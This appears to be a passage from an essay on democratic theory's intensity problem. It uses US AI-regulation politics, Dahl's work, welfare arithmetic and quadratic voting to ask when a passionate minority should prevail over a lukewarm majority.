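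Election results that the swing to Democrats cannot explain are better evidence. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost after Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants AI regulation, spent over $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, though he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate race after months of public defiance over AI safety. Both races involved too few voters to be strong evidence about the country.

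It is easier to show that politicians believed the issue mattered to voters. Brown's campaign used some of its limited airtime on data centres. Campaigns can misjudge what moves voters, but legislators who saw Brown and Hinojosa win may become more cautious about siding with AI companies, whether or not data centres decided either race.

### When the majority got its way

Shallow majorities do not always lose to determined opponents. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI from a Republican tax and spending bill. Under the moratorium, states that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Many AI firms feared a spread of state rules and stood to gain from the provision.

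Most Americans agreed with the 99 senators. In a national poll that April by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 58% said the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) interpret the vote as a case of agreement between lawmakers and the public.

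But the public may not have caused the result. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did state attorneys general and legislators. They would have lost some of their power to make or enforce laws, so they had concentrated interests too, and a Republican senator has more reason to listen to her state's governor than to a poll. The majority also had the easier task, since removing the moratorium left the law as it was. A margin of 99 to 1 can exaggerate how united senators were, because some may join the winning side once they know the outcome.

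State laws are a harder test because they require a legislature to act. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois adopted a law on AI audits in 2026, so AI rules can pass despite the industry's resources. But Democrats control both legislatures, and neither law shows that many voters demanded it.

These cases fit the narrower claim that a shallow majority is most likely to lose when its opponents include many voters or only need to block a change. In Congress, the companies would only need to block a federal testing law, which would have to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". If 41 senators can stop a bill, the companies need far fewer allies to block a safety law than they needed to override the states.

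### From data centres to safety rules

The CBS News exit poll found that people who distrust AI in general tend to oppose data centres too. Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. Annenberg found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected its effects on the country to be very positive.

Even so, a voter can hold both opinions and act on only one. A data centre has an address, a planned opening date and a council that can refuse it, while a rule on testing models for dangerous abilities has none of these. A resident who has beaten a rezoning proposal may feel no need to write to her senator about model testing. Restricting data centres also wouldn't do the same job as a testing rule. In the Ohio poll, 57% supported legal restrictions on the largest data centres and caps on their power use. Such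 limits might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but a company could still release an untested model.

The anger may carry over more easily among politicians than among voters. A legislator who hears that her constituents are furious about AI may not know which part angers them, and could support a safety law to show she has responded. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, said in the syndicated story in NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than pro-AI money. After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, called for protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", an aim broad enough to cover safety testing, taxes or help for displaced workers.

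She could equally respond with a law on electricity prices. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders treated the local votes as a reason for a national ban on data centres. Such a ban would respond to residents' anger without setting any standard for AI models. The companies have also begun to offer concessions. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full electricity and infrastructure costs of its data centres and to introduce new environmental protection plans. If promises like these satisfied residents, AI safety campaigners would lose their largest group of potential allies before Congress had voted on any rule for AI models.

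## Should people who care more get their way?

Even if an intense minority can defeat a shallow majority, that does not mean it should. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl described a case in which just over half of citizens slightly prefer one policy and just under half passionately want another. Majority rule gives the first group its way. Dahl thought that people who accept majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable in this case, and that probably nobody would want it in every situation. In *A Rejoinder* (1957), he called this the intensity problem and asked whether anyone could construct rules for social decisions that account for how strongly people care.

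Henry Mayo, another political theorist, agreed in 1960 that letting a lukewarm majority overrule a passionate minority almost as large would defy common sense and fair play. But he thought the case artificial and did not expect it to arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities.

Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on Dahl's book, describes two cases that worried Dahl. In one, an apathetic majority faces a minority with strong views. In the other, two groups of about equal size both feel strongly, and neither will accept defeat. His example of the second was the American Civil War, which he blamed on intense feelings about slavery in the western lands.

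Dahl examined two of the US constitution's supposed protections for intense minorities, the Senate and the courts' power to strike down laws, and found that neither solved the problem. Because every state has two senators, people in thinly populated states have more influence whether or not they care about a bill, and an intense minority spread evenly across the country gets no help. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019) recounts his evidence that the courts' power had mainly benefited the powerful, and that most civil-rights rulings up to his time had reduced liberties. The best known of these is the Dred Scott decision of 1857, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens.

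Dahl concluded that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, summarise his reasons: it is hard to observe intensity or to decide which cases qualify, and the American rules had other purposes. Dahl put more trust in a consensus on basic values, which keeps most laws within limits that nearly everyone accepts.

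The philosopher Douglas Morgan (1957), in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"*, called Dahl's perplexity about judging intensity "peculiar" and complained that Dahl had left the ethical issues unexplored. The two were not far apart on judging intensity, since Dahl also wrote that "we must guess intelligently about such things", though he doubted that we could do so by a fixed rule.

### Kendall and Carey's reply

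*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of them have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted, cannot face bridge, a film or more music, and badly wants to sit and talk. Letting him have his way seems fair and likely to prevent a quarrel.

Kendall and Carey separate the question of whether heeding intense preferences is fair from whether it preserves good relations. They reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, and they point out that Dahl gave no ethical justification for departing from majority rule, only an appeal to stability. They favor heeding intensity because a government that ignores it becomes unstable and loses the cooperation of people it needs to carry out its policies.

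Each side therefore has to foresee how the other will react. Kendall and Carey thought voters could not do this in an election, and they doubted that polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" usefully measured intensity. Members of Congress were better placed, because they spent their days with constituents, lobbyists and one another.

This standard is demanding for legislators, but a political system can meet it and still have a bad outcome. Kendall and Carey thought the American system probably deserved an "A+" for the years before the Civil War because Senator John Calhoun and others had clearly warned of what was coming, even though the warning did not prevent the war.

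Concern for stability can also favour the majority. *A Place at the Table, or the Whole Damn Dining Room?* (2018), an essay on US immigration policy, argues that a minority is more dangerous when it imposes policies that most people strongly oppose than when it fails to get its way. A shallow majority is unlikely to riot over a defeat on one gun law, but it might lose patience after defeats on many issues. A government that gives in to threats of non-cooperation also encourages more of them.

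### The argument from welfare

Suppose 70 people would each gain 1 unit of well-being from a law and 30 would each lose 3. The gains total 70 and the losses total 90, so the law does a net harm of 20 although 70% of people favour it. The opponents could compensate the supporters for giving up the law. If each opponent paid 2.5, each supporter would receive about 1.07, and everyone would be better off than under the law. In practice nobody makes such payments, so when the minority wins, the 70 supporters get neither the law nor compensation.

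On these grounds, caring more justifies a minority's victory only if the difference is large enough to outweigh the majority's numbers. In this example, each opponent's stake has to be more than 2.3 times each supporter's. In the pool-fence example, each owner had ten times as much at stake as the average household, but the rule's total benefits were still twice its costs. A legislator would have lost more votes by backing the rule than by opposing it, because someone with $2,000 at stake may well base their vote on the rule, while someone with $200 at stake will probably vote on something else. An election can therefore give an intense minority a victory that the welfare argument doesn't justify.

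The sum also requires measuring both sides' feelings on one scale. If the 30 opponents would really lose 2 each, the law has a net benefit of 10, so they have a reason to claim they would lose 3 each. Casella and Sanchez write that the problem of comparing intensity between people has no fully satisfactory solution. They add that without some notion of intensity, nobody could discuss inequality rigorously either.

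Strong feelings can also rest on mistakes. Mellman described misleading advertisements about hunters becoming criminals for lending a gun. A Nevada gun owner who believed them could feel strongly about a loss he would never suffer. If the 30 opponents expected to lose 3 each but would lose only 1, the law would have a net benefit of 40. Supporters can be wrong too, for example about how many deaths a law would prevent.

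Feelings that a group has encouraged are harder to discount. If the NRA taught gun owners to see permits as an attack on who they are, a permit law may now cause them real hurt. But counting that hurt in full rewards organisations for making their members feel threatened.

Some wrongs should not be allowed no matter how many people want them or how strongly. Morgan imagines a follower of James Madison replying that no number of votes could persuade him to accept wanton torture, and that a tally of feelings should not persuade him either. Many slaveholders cared intensely about slavery, and a tally of voters' feelings in the 1850s would have left out the enslaved people. In Dahl's reconstruction of Madison, a ruling group of any size is tyrannical if it severely deprives others of their natural rights. This definition avoids measuring intensity, but as Dahl objected, Madison's contemporaries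 did not agree on what those rights were.

### Can a frustrated majority be well represented?

Hill argues that a policy most people oppose is not necessarily a failure of representation. Elected politicians can respond to how strongly people feel, which a referendum mostly doesn't measure, so representative government may serve total welfare better than a referendum when a minority cares much more than the majority.

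He also counts what people spend to prove that they care. In the earlier example from his model, where each of three voters has a 25% chance of an intensity of 6 instead of 1, the minority wins about 14% of the time. Each time, the minority gains 6 and the majority loses 2, a net gain of 4, so the average gain per election is about 0.56. But every intense voter spends 0.5625 on political action, an average of about 0.42 per election across the three voters, which leaves a net gain of 0.14 for society. If the higher intensity were 5, the gain and the spending would cancel out. Below 5, the spending on letters and campaigning would exceed the gain from better decisions.

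The majority is worse off even when society as a whole gains, because its side sometimes loses and its intense members have to work to defend a policy they would otherwise have had without effort.

Reviewers of Hill's book questioned whether this reassurance applies to real politics. They thought candidates might well know more about how much voters care than about what the majority wants, the reverse of Hill's assumption. This, they said, would undermine the conclusion that frustrated majorities pose little or no problem for democracy. The 36-point error in politicians' estimates of support for background checks supports their view, because a majority that loses when legislators misjudge what it wants has not lost because its opponents cared more. The reviewers also asked what to conclude about people who lack the means to act.

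Hill argues that a billionaire has to give far more than someone living from payday to payday to show the same intensity. That is true of the sacrifice, but it protects poorer voters only if legislators give less weight to large donations from the rich, which they have little reason to do if they need the money. Hill also told the reviewers that he does not "necessarily think that frustrated majorities are a good thing". He added that if political action harms others, as when a protest turns violent, the minority must care even more for society to be better off overall.

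Dahl had faced a similar complaint about his description of existing democracies as government by many competing minorities, in contrast to dictatorship by one. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, reports that critics considered this a thinly disguised defense of elite rule and mass apathy. Dahl replied that he was describing these systems, not recommending them. Krouse largely sided with the critics, because Dahl had also praised the American system for giving any active and legitimate group a good chance of being heard. An inactive group does not have that chance, however much its members have at stake.

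A minority's greater effort also doesn't always show that it cares more. Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) model a group choosing between two options, whose members can push for their favourite or declare themselves neutral. There is always an equilibrium in which the majority pushes harder and wins. In a large enough group, there is usually another in which the minority pushes hard enough to more than make up for its smaller numbers. The same people, with the same feelings, could end up in either equilibrium, depending on what they expect of one another.

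### Quadratic voting as a way to decide

*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proposes a voting rule that would take account of how strongly people care without anyone having to judge it. Each citizen would receive a stock of "voice credits" to spend on many decisions. Casting n votes on one question would require n² credits, as in the surveys that use this method, but here the votes would determine the result.

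Let a voter's stake s be the number of credits she would give to get her way, and let p be the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. She chooses the number of votes n that maximizes psn − n². Another vote is worth ps to her and uses about 2n more credits, so she stops when n = ps/2. If p is the same for everyone, a person with three times the stake buys three times as many votes, and the side with the larger total stake wins.

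Other prices do not have this property. In the table, each supporter of a law would gain 1 and each opponent would lose 3. The votes are scaled so that every supporter casts one. The law does net harm with 70 supporters and 30 opponents, and net good with 85 supporters and 15 opponents.

| Price of n votes | Votes per opponent | 70 supporters, 30 opponents | 85 supporters, 15 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
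| n to the power 1.5 | 9 | 70 to 270: fails | 85 to 135: fails, wrongly |
| n squared | 3 | 70 to 90: fails | 85 to 45: passes |
| n cubed | 1.7 | 70 to 52: passes, wrongly | 85 to 26: passes |
| One vote each | 1 | 70 to 30: passes, wrongly | 85 to 15: passes |

As the price of each additional vote gets closer to a flat rate, the voter who cares most ends up deciding the outcome alone, while a price that rises more and more steeply leads everyone to buy one vote, which is ordinary majority rule.

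Casella and Sanchez tested a simplified version of quadratic voting on four propositions drafted for California's 2016 ballot. About half of their 647 online participants used it, choosing between one vote on each proposition and fewer votes that each counted for more. Everyone also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered to them. Quadratic voting and majority rule gave the same four results. The researchers then redrew their sample 10,000 times, and a minority won at least one proposition in about 30% of the draws.

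They scored each system on a scale where 0% meant deciding by coin toss and 100% meant always siding with the larger total of points. Quadratic voting averaged 98% and majority rule 94%, a difference too small to be statistically clear. Total welfare fell in 31% of the draws where a minority won something. One reason may be that 40% of participants put everything into a single heavy vote, while the theory recommended doing so for only 24%. Quadratic voting probably does some good, but majority rule left little room for improvement on these questions.

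If people pay for votes with money, the wealthy can buy more influence. Lalley and Weyl accept that this could be unjust and prefer credits. *Quadratic Voting*, an online encyclopedia entry, reports that the legal scholar Richard Hasen expects unequal wealth to affect what credits are worth in practice. It also reports that Goodman and Porter proved that quadratic voting produces the best policy only under restrictive conditions.

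Collusion could do more damage. One person with 100 credits can buy ten votes on a question, but if she persuades 100 people to spend one credit each, they get 100 votes for the same total. Groups that already know how to mobilise their members would find this easiest, so the method could strengthen the organisations whose influence it was meant to replace. Lalley and Weyl cite calculations in which collusion seldom causes more than a small loss of welfare, but they call political uses "far more speculative" than surveys and advise against them without further smaller-scale experiments.

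A deeper objection is that citizens are equals and should have an equal say on each law, however strongly they feel about it. Defenders can answer that everyone gets the same total number of voting credits. But a cleaner with urgent worries about rent, wages, buses and her son's school has to divide her credits among them, while a comfortable pool owner can spend nearly all of his on a pool-fencing law. He would then have more say than she does over whether her son is safe near his pool.

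### When people do not know what they have at stake

Every version of the welfare argument so far assumes that people know what a law would do for them, but with risks they often don't. Suppose that without the law, one of the 70 supporters, nobody knows which, will lose a child, a loss of 140 on the same scale. Each supporter has a 1 in 70 chance of that loss, and so an average stake of 2, even if they all feel it as 1. The law's true benefits are then 140 and the losses it imposes are 90. Quadratic voting would still reject it by 90 votes to 70, because people buy votes according to what they believe is at stake.

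If the loss were 70 instead of 140, a feeling of 1 each would be exactly right. Mild support for a safety rule can therefore be an accurate response to a small chance of a terrible loss rather than a sign of ignorance. But the parent who will suffer the loss is in the shallow majority only because nobody can tell her in advance. If she knew, she would care more than anyone else in the dispute.

Other people are not counted at all. A fence rule that lasts for 30 years will protect children who are not yet born, and they cannot vote, write letters or spend credits. A rule on testing AI models might protect people from a biological weapon that nobody has built. The testing rule might also harm unidentified people, such as patients who would die because it delayed an AI system that could have helped find a drug for them. Low intensity among today's voters is weak evidence of how much either group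 has at stake.

This reasoning is dangerous because it lets officials defend almost any rule by saying that people would demand it if they understood the risk. A developer can likewise say that neighbours would welcome a data centre if they understood the tax revenue. *Philosopher Kings* (2003) quotes Dahl's warning that "philosopher kings are hard to come by". Officials also have their own interests, and may confuse what people need with what their agency wants to do.

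Claims about hidden stakes deserve more trust when other people can check them. A regulator can publish her estimate of the deaths a rule would prevent, with the data behind it, and survey people before and after they read the best case on each side. If supporters still care little once they know the risk, she can no longer attribute their indifference to ignorance. Ontario's government overrode local councils to secure climate benefits that would mostly go to people elsewhere, many of them not yet born. It may have been right about those benefits, but many people living near the turbines still voted against it.
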